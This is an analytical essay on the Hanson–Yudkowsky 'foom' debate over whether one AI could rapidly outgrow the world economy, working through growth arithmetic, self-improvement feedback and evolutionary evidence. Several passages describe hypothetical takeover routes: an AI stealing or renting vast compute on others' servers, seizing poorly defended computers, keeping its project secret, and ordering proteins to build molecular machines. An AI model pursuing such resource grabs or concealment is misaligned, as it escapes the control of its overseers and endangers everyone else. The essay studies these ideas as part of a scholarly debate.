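# Could a small program on modest hardware multiply economic growth, and what would justify predicting it?

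## What is being predicted, in numbers

"Foom" is a nickname for a fast, local rise of one artificial intelligence (AI) system from unimportance to far greater ability than everything else in the world. The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer successor. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later theorists made the much more specific prediction that a small team with a few new ideas about how thinking works could write the first such program and run it on ordinary hardware, and that it could outgrow the whole world economy within days to a few years.

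The best-known argument over this prediction was between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. They traded posts in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. In June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street, on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. The audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it, with many more people undecided. Both men restated their cases in 2013, Hanson in a short post and Yudkowsky in a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. MIRI collected the posts, the debate transcript and the report in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*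 (2013).

### Growth rates and doubling times

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so at that rate the world economy would double in about 23 years.

| Growth per year | 100 units become, after a year | Time to double |
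| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 103 | 23 years |
| 30% | 130 | 2.6 years |
| 300% | 400 | 6 months |
| 3,000% | 3,100 | about 10 weeks |

Each row multiplies the percentage by ten, but the doubling time shrinks by a factor of nine, then five, then two and a half. For very fast growth, doubling times are easier to think in. The other unit that matters here is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten, which takes about 3.3 doublings.

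Hanson, though sceptical about foom, expected faster growth than the bottom row shows. He extrapolated from the rare transitions in which growth had jumped to a higher rate, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. In 2008 he wrote that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the world economy would then double every week to month. Doubling every month multiplies output by about four thousand in a year. He gave a chance of a quarter to a half that the old pattern would not continue.

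### Code, compute and insight

A code base is all the instructions that programmers write for a program. It can be short even when the finished system is enormous. For example, the code that trains a modern language model is tiny compared with the billions of numbers that training produces, and those numbers hold most of the information the model uses.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment on an AI system, measured in elementary operations. A 2 GHz processor core, ordinary for a desktop computer in 2008, goes through two billion steps a second, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup> in a week.

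An algorithmic insight is an idea that lets a program do more with the same compute and data. For example, finding a name in an unordered list of a million names means checking half a million entries on average. If the list is alphabetical, a program can check the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes at most twenty checks on the same hardware. That insight helps with one narrow task, but foom requires comparably powerful insights about thinking in general, including the thinking that goes into finding further insights.

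### Five claims that can come apart

The prediction combines several claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest.

- The code base is small, because a few insights do most of the work.
- The compute is modest. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" and spoke of a first working prototype on a 2 GHz processor.
- The rise is sudden, so that the system goes from negligible to dominant before anyone has much time to react.
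- The rise is local. One project or system pulls away while everyone else, rival AI projects included, stays behind.
- The rise is large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

A short program might need a data centre to run, which would rule out modest hardware. A decisive idea might appear in a published paper and reach every laboratory within a month, making the change sudden but not local. A single firm could also gradually build up an unbeatable lead over thirty years. Hanson himself forecast the change in world growth but almost none of the other features. He thought that computer emulations of scanned human brains would probably arrive before hand-written AI, and he expected the gains to spread through a whole economy. At Jane Street he said, "I agree that growth could happen very quickly," but he questioned how local it would be.

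The AI runs on modest hardware only at the start. In the scenario Yudkowsky sketched in 2013, it then rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to orders of magnitude more hardware on other people's servers.

In November 2008, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful", and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. Five independent claims at even odds would all be true together only about 3% of the time, so someone can give the combination a low probability without thinking any one claim unlikely. But the claims are not independent. If a few undiscovered insights account for most of intelligence, it becomes more likely that the program would be short, that it would run on cheap hardware, and that one team could gain a surprise lead. Hanson likewise wrote in 2011 that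 the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He expected many small innovations from many people, while Yudkowsky expected a few deep ones.

### A system's ability and the world's growth

An AI's capability and the economy's growth rate are different quantities and can change at different times, so one AI could become vastly more capable without the economy growing vastly faster at the same time.

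Suppose a system starts by producing a billionth of the world's output, and its output doubles every day. After 20 days it produces about 0.1% of the world's output, too little to show up in growth statistics. On day 27 it reaches about 13%, and on day 30 it passes the rest of the world. Someone watching only world output would see normal growth for almost the whole month.

Yudkowsky holds a stronger version of this view. In a discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said he mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ended abruptly, and that "there's never a point with 3000%/year". Part of his reasoning was that regulation and slow adoption keep moderately useful AI out of the economic figures, while a sufficiently capable system would not need anyone's permission. Christiano instead predicted that world output would double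 over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, six times the present rate, which would be obvious to everyone.

The separation works in the other direction as well. Yudkowsky's 2013 report warns that the intelligence explosion is not the same thesis as a general economic speedup, and it sets out a scenario, "intelligence combustion", in which the speedup happens alone. There, AIs take over the world's mental work bit by bit, no single system matters much, and the economy's doubling time falls gradually to somewhere between a month and a year. (Yudkowsky took that range from a 1998 paper of Hanson's; the week-to-month figure is Hanson's guess of 2008.)

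Hanson tied foom to economic growth. He argued in 2013 that a system able to overpower the world in a weekend would amount to a sudden and lasting jump in the growth of the world's overall capacity, so past jumps of that kind are the natural comparison. That is reasonable if capacity means everything the system could do. But measured output would not necessarily rise first, and on Yudkowsky's view an ordinary growth figure for 2026 is not evidence against foom, though it is not evidence for it either.

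### Twenty orders of magnitude in a week?

Near the end of the blog exchange, in *What Core Argument?* (December 2008), Hanson tried to work out how large a rise Yudkowsky was predicting. He took the claim to be that one AI would go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world "within roughly a week". He guessed that this meant over twenty orders of magnitude of growth, "or 60 doublings".

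The conversion is slightly off, because 60 doublings make 18 orders of magnitude and 20 orders need 66 doublings. Fitting that many into a week means one doubling every two and a half hours. At its present growth rate, the world economy would take about 1,500 years to grow by the same factor.

Hanson explained the twenty orders of magnitude in the comments under his post. He was measuring total capacity to do things, "something like economic product". He reasoned that the world has about ten orders of magnitude of humans, so anything able to take it over must have roughly that much more capacity than one human. The AI presumably starts far below a single human, which adds the other ten orders. He gave no calculation for that starting point, so those ten are a guess.

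Twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right to Yudkowsky, except perhaps for the tail end, once the AI had nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He instead proposed "some number of years" to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement from there to nanotechnology, then some further orders after that. Two to six orders is 7 to 20 doublings, compared with 66 for twenty orders.

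Hanson and Yudkowsky were probably not counting the same thing, though. Hanson's unit was something like output, while Yudkowsky was thinking of problem-solving ability. In the same thread, Yudkowsky estimated that people waste so much effort on red herrings and silly ideas that a better mind could do the cognitive part of science a thousand times faster. On Hanson's scale, Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude, starting from one human, would give the system the capacity of a million people, which is still four orders of magnitude less than the world's. Nanotechnology has to supply the rest. Yudkowsky's smaller number therefore moves much of the growth to a later stage, but the overall prediction is still not modest. It depends on whether a system with the ability of a million people could invent such a technology and build it quickly.

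He also loosened the timetable. On 1 December he had defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. On 11 December, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that his core argument did not require a foom to take only a week and would still hold if it took two years. The statements are compatible if the years of preparation before the critical point do not count, but each one quoted alone suggests a very different prediction.

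Yudkowsky expected the speed to be extreme, either fast or slow, because of a count of operations. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. Some sixty orders of magnitude separate the shortest physically meaningful time from the age of the universe, and only four separate a week from a century. A self-improving AI would therefore probably take less than a week or more than a century. He called this "a pretty naive version" of the story, and it is, because it treats the speed of AI research as equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. If the research includes training runs that last weeks, or waiting for new chips, its pace is tied to timescales in the very range that the argument treats as unlikely.

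Growth of twenty orders of magnitude over two years means doubling every eleven days, which is within the range of a week to a month that Hanson himself predicted for the next world economy. If Yudkowsky's two to six orders of magnitude took the whole two years, the doubling time would be five to sixteen weeks, slower than Hanson's forecast. Speed alone is therefore hardly an objection to the two-year version, but it is still in dispute whether one system could grow that fast while the rest of the world did not.

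Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". The arithmetic partly supports both of them. With steady doubling and Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude, the system would have the capacity of about one human at the halfway mark, so there might be little to see in the first year. But it would reach the capacity of ten thousand people, as many as work at a large company, about seven months before it matched the world. In the one-week version, the same warning period would last about two days. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post added that the longer a foom takes, the greater the chance that another one starts somewhere else, a problem that secrecy does not solve.

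## Yudkowsky's case that a few insights could set off a sudden jump

Complicated things rarely get much better all at once. Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, made this point about cities: nobody expects a flash of insight to produce a theory of cities so good that the first city built on it overwhelms all the others. A city works well when its builders get a great many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds. Yudkowsky's case is an attempt to explain why minds could be different. He set it out in his posts of late 2008 and reworked it in the 2013 report. It needs four things to be true:

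- Some undiscovered ideas about thinking are powerful enough to make many further improvements cheap.
- An AI can apply such ideas to its own design, so that each gain makes it better at finding the next.
- The returns are high enough for this to keep going, instead of petering out after a few rounds.
- Most of the gains stay inside the system that made them.

The returns matter most, since an AI could have the ideas and full access to its own code and still run out of improvements.

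### Cascades, insights and cycles

Yudkowsky named several ways that steady effort can produce uneven progress. In a cascade, one improvement makes the next possible. Farming let people settle and trade regularly, traders needed records of debts, and the records turned into writing. Farming also produced surpluses that fed specialists. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, suspected that one person who thinks about a subject for a lifetime gets further than a hundred farmers who occasionally wonder about it. He guessed that a cascade also carried our ancestors from ape to human, with skill at modelling other minds leading to self-modelling, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded cleverness even more. He ended that list with "or something", because fossils don't show the order in which these abilities developed. If he is roughly right, natural selection could have worked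 at the same rate throughout and still produced what looks like a jump.

Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. A creature that understands addition needs none of these special cases. Calculus similarly made a whole range of physics problems easier to solve.

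Hanson had no reason to deny that history contains cascades and insights, but they are not enough for foom. A cascade can stop at any step, and, as Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. Self-sustaining growth requires a cycle, in which a process's output becomes its input, as in Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor.

### The multiplication factor

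When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits that each split causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite and slowly withdrew a rod that absorbed neutrons. At first, each time they moved the rod, the radiation rose a little and levelled off. When they pulled it out another twelve inches, k reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

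The same arithmetic applies to an AI's improvements to itself. Suppose the first improvement is worth one unit, and each improvement leads to others that are together worth k times as much. After n rounds the total is 1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + ... + k<sup>n−1</sup>. If k is below 1, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − k).

| k | Total after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
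| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 39 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 64 | 2.1 million |
| 1.2 | 26 | 45,000 | more than 10<sup>79</sup> |
| 1.2, falling by 2% a round | 19 | 41 | 41 |

Whether k is above or below 1 matters enormously in the long run, but passing 1 doesn't cause a sudden jump. After ten rounds, a k of 0.99 and a k of 1.01 give similar results. A sudden rise requires k well above 1 and short rounds. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2013, using Fermi's nuclear pile. About 0.6% of the neutrons in a pile are released late, and Fermi's pile got above 1 only because of them. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Foom is the claim that an AI would be prompt in this sense, able to reinvest its gains at once without waiting years for a new chip factory.

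The last row of the table shows the main weakness of the comparison. Splits in a pile are much alike, so k stays where the engineers set it, but improvements to a program vary in difficulty, and an AI would probably make the easy ones first. If k starts at 1.2 but falls by 2% each round, the gains grow for about ten rounds and then shrink, and the total never exceeds 41. The pile shows that feedback can have a threshold, but it isn't evidence of what k is for AI research or whether it would stay above 1.

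Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He wrote in 2013 that he did not mean to argue by analogy, and that nobody understood thinking the way Fermi understood neutrons. A reader of the 2008 post had already objected that Hanson could accept the whole story about Fermi without changing his mind about anything.

The self-improving programs that Yudkowsky knew of had all stopped improving. An optimizing compiler, for example, makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own code. In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky generously assumed that a faster compiler also has time to find more speedups. Even then, it becomes 20% faster than the original, then 24%, then 24.8%, and never gets past 25%, because each gain is a fifth of the previous one (k = 0.2).

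EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980, worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including its rules for revising rules. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before, but then ran out of useful changes to make to itself. Yudkowsky thought it stalled because it lacked insight and changed itself either blindly or by simple recipes. Lenat concluded that the obstacle was too little knowledge rather than the wrong design. Hanson counted that conclusion as evidence for his own side, but a single program's failure to keep improving is consistent with either explanation.

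### Using better tools and running on them

People have improved their tools for thousands of years without setting off a sudden jump. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that AI would be different because it could improve the thing that does the improving. An AI that writes a better chess program is no better at programming than before. But if it finds a better way to store and retrieve memories, and its own memory uses the old method, it can switch to the new one and become better at whatever it does next, including the search for more improvements. People can't do this. They invented writing, science and computers, which help them think, but they still think with the brains that natural selection gave them.

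This argument identifies a real difference, but how much it matters depends on how strongly the gains feed back. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) illustrates this with bonds. Someone who owns $100,000 of bonds paying 5% and spends all the interest will still have $100,000 after fifty years. If he reinvests 80% of the interest, he will have about $711,000. If he reinvests a tenth of a percent of it, he technically has the same kind of feedback, but he will barely notice the effect.

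Yudkowsky then considered Intel, whose engineers use computers to design better chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every eighteen months. He guessed that the doubling would take nineteen months if the engineers had computers from ten years earlier, and seventeen if they had computers from ten years later. One reader objected that nobody could design or simulate a modern chip on old hardware. Yudkowsky didn't believe old hardware would slow Intel down much, but said he would accept correction from someone who worked there.

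If the engineers are themselves programs running on the chips they design, they double in speed whenever the chips do. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the next takes nine, and the one after that four and a half, so mathematically the speed becomes infinite after three years. If y is the time the engineers have experienced and chip speed grows as e<sup>y</sup>, then dy/dt = e<sup>y</sup>, and the solution y = −ln(C − t) goes to infinity when t reaches C. Physical limits would stop this, but an ordinary setback would barely delay it. If the engineers ran 64 times as fast as people and got stuck for ten years of their own time, everyone else would wait about eight weeks.

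Yudkowsky said plainly that the scenario in this model was not going to happen. The model assumes that factories, robots and instruments speed up along with the engineers, and that minds get faster but not smarter. Hanson commented under the post that the model was "extremely stark" and left out items that even the simplest models of economic growth usually include. He also thought that feedback loops were nothing special. For example, better transport creates bigger markets, bigger markets allow more specialization, and specialists build better transport. The economy is full of such loops, and its growth has not exploded. Yudkowsky answered that none of them rewrites the brains of the people involved. That is true, but it doesn't show how strong a loop that did so would be.

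### The narrow keyhole

In his most ambitious argument, Yudkowsky tried to avoid this uncertainty. Natural selection put steady pressure on brains, which improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. Human brains then stayed about the same while technology grew exponentially. If a mind can now use what it produces to redesign itself, he argued, progress should either stall or explode. Growth at a pace people would find comfortable would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compared this to flying through a keyhole.

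In the simplest mathematical model, progress doesn't have to either explode or stall. Suppose that an AI's ability y improves at a rate y<sup>a</sup>, where a measures how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. If a is above 1, y goes to infinity in a finite time. If a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If a is anywhere between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing without exploding or stalling. With a = 0.5, for example, it eventually grows with the square of time. Researchers have since tried to find where real research falls by estimating its returns.

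Exponential growth can be fast or slow, depending on a constant that sets the doubling time, which could be a day or a century. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* raised this objection and asked why Yudkowsky didn't try to estimate the constant.

Yudkowsky refused on principle to predict the trajectory in numbers, because he thought it would contain too many jumps and bottlenecks. Another reader asked how he could then know that the keyhole was narrow. He answered that one can estimate how small a gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without predicting the asteroid's path. The argument works for asteroids because astronomers know roughly how wide the range of possible paths is. Nobody had a comparable range for AI, so his claim that the keyhole was narrow is closer to an assertion than a result.

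### Spare hardware

Yudkowsky also described events that could push a slow project over the threshold. Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make all its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents many more. Even if 10,000 times the compute makes it only ten times faster, the work would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement to the code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware. The step is plausible if the AI is already improving itself and its methods benefit from extra hardware, two conditions that Yudkowsky stated.

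Yudkowsky thought computers were already far better than AI needed. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor performs two billion steps in that time, so he suspected that much of the brain's parallel machinery only makes up for its slowness. In a comment of December 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the time, and perhaps even a 1996 desktop, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human one. He said this was a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it". So in 2008 the claim that foom needs only modest hardware rested on a hunch that evolution had designed the brain badly.

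The AI would get another boost when it learned to do AI theory. A program that can edit its own code but doesn't understand why the code works will soon get stuck, as EURISKO did. Yudkowsky expected the real jump to start when an AI could write a better edition of the standard AI textbook. A reader pointed out that building up to such an AI, one skill at a time, might give people years or decades of warning.

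The last item on Yudkowsky's 2008 list was "magic", meaning methods that nobody has thought of yet. He argued that Victorians could imagine flying machines but not nanotechnology, and that a mind smarter than people and looking for shortcuts should surprise us at least as much as nanotechnology would have surprised them. This is a good reason to be unsure how fast an AI could improve, but a weaker reason to expect foom in particular, because there could also be obstacles that nobody has thought of.

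Faster thinking also helps less if the thinker has to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky agreed in 2013 that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still mostly be held back by limited telescope time. But he argued that because most laboratories close at night, most research must be limited by how fast people think rather than by equipment. The same reasoning could count against him in AI research, since a laboratory whose processors run experiments all night seems more like an observatory, where equipment is the limit.

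### Apes, humans and the returns on thinking

There is a respectable argument that the returns on self-improvement are low. In many computing problems, each equal step in performance takes several times as much work as the one before. An AI that does 1,000 units of work might then gain 3 units of ability (the base-10 logarithm of 1,000). If it adds those 3 units to its effort, the resulting 1,003 units of work yield only 3.0013 units of ability, and improvement practically stops. Yudkowsky called this outcome an "intelligence fizzle", and his main evidence against it came from human evolution.

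Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans have been to the Moon. The change was also quick by evolutionary standards, taking roughly 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, the second step should have taken far longer than the first, unless it was a far smaller step. Yudkowsky admitted judging the size of the steps by eye, from tools, campfires and the shape of throats.

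Yudkowsky made a more careful argument from brain size. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain would evolve to be smaller, but our ancestors' brains grew. Better wiring must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient lamps can lead people to buy more light. When he announced the report, Yudkowsky singled this out as an idea readers wouldn't have heard before. He also warned that brain growth is not direct evidence of how intelligence scales with size.

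Natural selection kept improving brains even though it is a very poor way to design anything. It can't plan ahead, and it loses most beneficial mutations. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population, and in a population of half a million this takes about 875 generations. If natural selection could keep improving brains, Yudkowsky argued, engineers who understand what they are doing should be able to as well. He said he would be astonished if people took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*.

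Hanson replied in 2008 that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. If Yudkowsky really had ruled them out for natural selection, he added, the result would be worth publishing. One problem with Yudkowsky's argument is that selection for better brains may have been much stronger in the human line, so brains could have improved steadily even as each improvement became harder. Yudkowsky's 2013 report answers part of this objection well, by noting that mutations with tiny benefits usually disappear, so the benefit of each successful mutation can't have fallen very far.

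Hanson's stronger objection was that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is mostly due to culture. Language, free hands and wider ranges let humans pass on what they learned, and culture does little until there is enough of it to build on itself. A small difference between brains could then lead to an enormous difference in results, without a much better brain design. If that is right, the Moon landing is much better evidence of what accumulated knowledge can do than of what a better brain can do alone.

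Yudkowsky took this seriously in 2013 and argued both sides over several rounds. He accepted that humans had probably crossed some one-time threshold in sharing knowledge. But he doubted that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, however well they communicated, or that a species as young as ours had already crossed every important threshold. AIs could copy themselves and might exchange whole skills directly, which people can't do. These doubts are reasonable, but they are guesses about minds that have never existed and no longer come from the fossil record.

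The evidence from evolution counts against the view that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since there is no sign of this between ape and human. It provides little evidence about what happens above the human level, though, and even less about speed. If steady effort produced steady gains in intelligence, feeding the gains back would give exponential growth, but we can't tell from fossils how long an AI's intelligence would take to double. Evolution also selects for traits that leave more descendants, and these differ from the abilities an AI would need, as Yudkowsky illustrated by noting that the mathematician John von Neumann had only one child.

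### Six reasons to expect undiscovered insights

High returns on self-improvement would help an AI only if there were powerful improvements left to find. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his July 2011 summary of the Jane Street debate, Hanson did not count the advantages of silicon or self-modifying code among these improvements, because every competing AI team has them. One team can get ahead and stay ahead only if it finds an insight into the design of thinking that the others lack, then uses it to find the next insight before they catch up. Hanson listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting such insights, and answered each.

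1. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common factor behind intelligence. Hanson replied that this could come from clever people marrying each other, from skills that support one another, or from some general resource in brain chemistry. Nothing suggests that people with high IQs have a piece of brain design that others lack. Yudkowsky himself had called this "pretty weak evidence" at the debate.

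2. Human reasoning has many specific faults. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and that it isn't clear how much these faults hurt people in real decisions. Cheaper computing would make minds more reliable without a new design. Yudkowsky has the better of this one on whether improvement is possible, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. But a mind could have a lot of room for improvement and still need thousands of separate repairs.

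3. Humans completely dominate chimpanzees. Hanson's answer was culture, as above. He added that farming and industry also gave their pioneers an advantage, but other people could copy them, while chimpanzees couldn't copy humans.

4. Chimpanzees can't work as scientists. Hanson replied that people with low IQs can't either, and nobody thinks that they have a different brain architecture. Chimpanzees don't even do simple jobs that they seem clever enough for, and he put this down to temperament: people have domesticated very few species, and most animals refuse to take orders. This explains the simple jobs well enough, but an obedient chimpanzee would presumably still fail at physics.

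5. The invention of science brought progress in many fields at once, so a single general idea can be very powerful. Hanson thought that people had probably tried similar things many times before, and that science succeeded only once there were enough people in contact with each other. It didn't require any change to the brain. That last point is correct, but it doesn't quite meet the argument, because a method of thinking can be a powerful insight even if it runs on an old brain.

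6. Researchers who work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, concentrate on architecture and share little content. Hanson replied that they were a small group, and that the great majority of AI researchers collected small insights. Universities also discouraged the large team projects that would bring a lot of content together. What researchers choose to work on is weak evidence about minds in any case.

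Most of these reasons concern whether better minds are possible or whether general abilities are useful. Hanson agreed that superintelligent machines would exist someday, but he doubted that a few big discoveries would account for them. The reason that bears most directly on this doubt is the invention of science, whose history he and Yudkowsky interpreted differently.

### Why one system would pull ahead

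Even very high returns would not give one AI a decisive lead if its rivals could copy every improvement. Yudkowsky's 2013 report compared two cases that AI might resemble. China's economy was growing faster than Australia's because China could easily import knowledge from other countries. Chimpanzees never caught up with humans because human genes didn't spread to them.

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the gains from AI self-improvement would stay where they were made, much as genes stay within a species, as long as sharing between AIs remained hard. AI projects at the time had such different designs that they shared data and a few general algorithms, but almost nothing that a program had learned. Even two AIs with identical code that separately saw their first apple would store the idea in different ways. An improvement to one program's code would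 be just as hard to use in another. Yudkowsky said that anyone who expected sharing to become easier would have to argue for it. His reasoning is strong if sharing stays hard, but much weaker if successful projects settle on similar designs. He himself made an exception for AIs that the same programmers had built on the same architecture.

He also ruled out an economy of specialized AIs that could match people only as a group. He thought an AI able to do biological research as well as a person would need most of the machinery of a general mind, so it could learn other jobs too. He compared an AI that could do the research but not learn other jobs to a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He did leave room for a slower route, in which programmers use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, without the AI being able to redesign itself.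 He called that less likely and said it would count against him to some degree.

Fast growth can keep gains within one project even when ideas spread to others. Suppose two projects follow the same path a week apart. If ability doubles every month, the leader is about 18% ahead. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable and may be able to stop its rival from catching up. The claim that one system would win therefore depends heavily on growth being fast.

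One system would still have to outdo the combined thinking of humanity. A crude count of seven billion brains, each with 10<sup>14</sup> connections firing a hundred times a second, gives about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second. Yudkowsky thought this greatly overstated the competition, because most people aren't scientists, scientists repeat each other's work and spend much of their time on other things, and human brains are bad at the kind of thinking that science requires. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to a problem such as improving AI. Each of his reasons for lowering the estimate is sensible, but he never put numbers on them, and his conclusion holds only if together they lower it by many orders of magnitude.

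The AI would also have to turn its thinking into physical power. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within three days, and uses the proteins to build molecular machines. When Yudkowsky first described this in 2008, Hanson doubted that a handful of mail-order proteins would be enough to overpower everyone else. Yudkowsky pointed out that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are already general-purpose factories that can copy themselves. This makes the route conceivable, but it doesn't show that an AI could get it right without years of trial and error.

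By 2013 Yudkowsky had become less specific about how a foom would happen. The project might belong to a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government, and a basement project on a cheap processor was now just one possibility. It might succeed through a basic breakthrough, or because somebody with money used an unprecedented amount of computing power on methods that scaled tolerably well. The period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last seconds, days, months or years. He still expected better algorithms to matter more than better hardware, and he still held that once the returns on self-improvement were high enough, the AI would keep improving itself.

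## The case that a cheap and simple learning algorithm remains to be found

Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump because an AI would keep improving its own design. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), a physicist by training who works on the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, predicts a similar jump without relying on self-improvement. His post is the fullest recent defence of the older view that a small, unknown team with little hardware will build superintelligence, AI that works things out much better and faster than people in practically every field.

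By his estimate, more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect large language models to get there by a smooth path. A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly by predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Byrnes thinks this is the wrong kind of algorithm. His argument goes roughly like this:

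1. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. It starts out random and learns from experience.
2. The design of the whole brain has to fit into the genome, so it can't be very complicated. He calls the undiscovered part a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".
3. Someone who understood it could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card.
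4. Once such a program did anything impressive, it would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent.
5. That would take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all if a single training run went the whole way.

### One brain design for every job

Byrnes points out that the world contains eight billion copies of basically one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design or pilot a remote-controlled robot can learn how. People with that same brain invented farming, science and rockets, though our ancestors needed none of these on the savannah. People can also create things that nobody taught them, as when deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language created their own sign language. Byrnes doesn't expect an LLM trained on text without grammar to invent it.

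So at least one general learning algorithm exists, but AI researchers may already have found most of it. One commenter on the post quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has worked out many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter added that several quite different network designs now perform about as well as the one most LLMs use. Designs that were all close to the best method would perform similarly, but another reader replied that these might just share a limitation.

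Brain recordings also show that LLMs and the brain's language areas process text in partly similar ways. Byrnes had addressed this kind of evidence in the comments on his earlier post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He imagined that the visual cortex used one type of neural network and scientists had invented only a cruder type. They would find similar features in similar layers and might announce a match, though they were still missing the better algorithm. This is a good reason not to treat the similarity as decisive, but it doesn't show that a better algorithm exists.

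### How much design the genome can hold

The human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long. There are four possible letters, so each one carries two bits, and the whole genome comes to about 775 megabytes (MB). Much of it has no known function.

| Part of the genome | Approximate share | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 100% | 775 MB |
| Letters that natural selection seems to preserve | 10% | 80 MB |
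| Letters that code for proteins | 1.5% | 12 MB |

These letters also build the liver and the immune system, and many genes do jobs in several organs, so nobody can directly measure the brain's share. One of Byrnes's readers estimated that share at 1 MB but gave no calculation. A reasonable ceiling is 80 MB, and the cortex's learning rules probably need far less. At 40 characters a line, 80 MB of code would be two million lines and 1 MB would be 25,000. The ceiling therefore limits the design's complexity, but still allows one that would take a large software company years to write.

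The genome is too small to specify each of the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. An adult brain has about 100 trillion of them, and even one bit for each would take up 12.5 million MB, about 16,000 times the size of the genome. Genes can therefore only provide rules for growing and adjusting synapses, and chance and experience must determine the details.

Those rules may still contain a lot of detail. Natural selection tested them over millions of lifetimes, so a newborn brain may owe much of its ability to settings that nobody could guess from the general design. Byrnes mostly rejects this view and thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. The genome also relies on chemistry that it doesn't have to describe. For example, a gene gives the sequence of a protein, and physics folds it into shape. Programmers who wanted the same effect would have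 to work out which parts of that chemistry matter.

### Short programs can be hard to find and expensive to run

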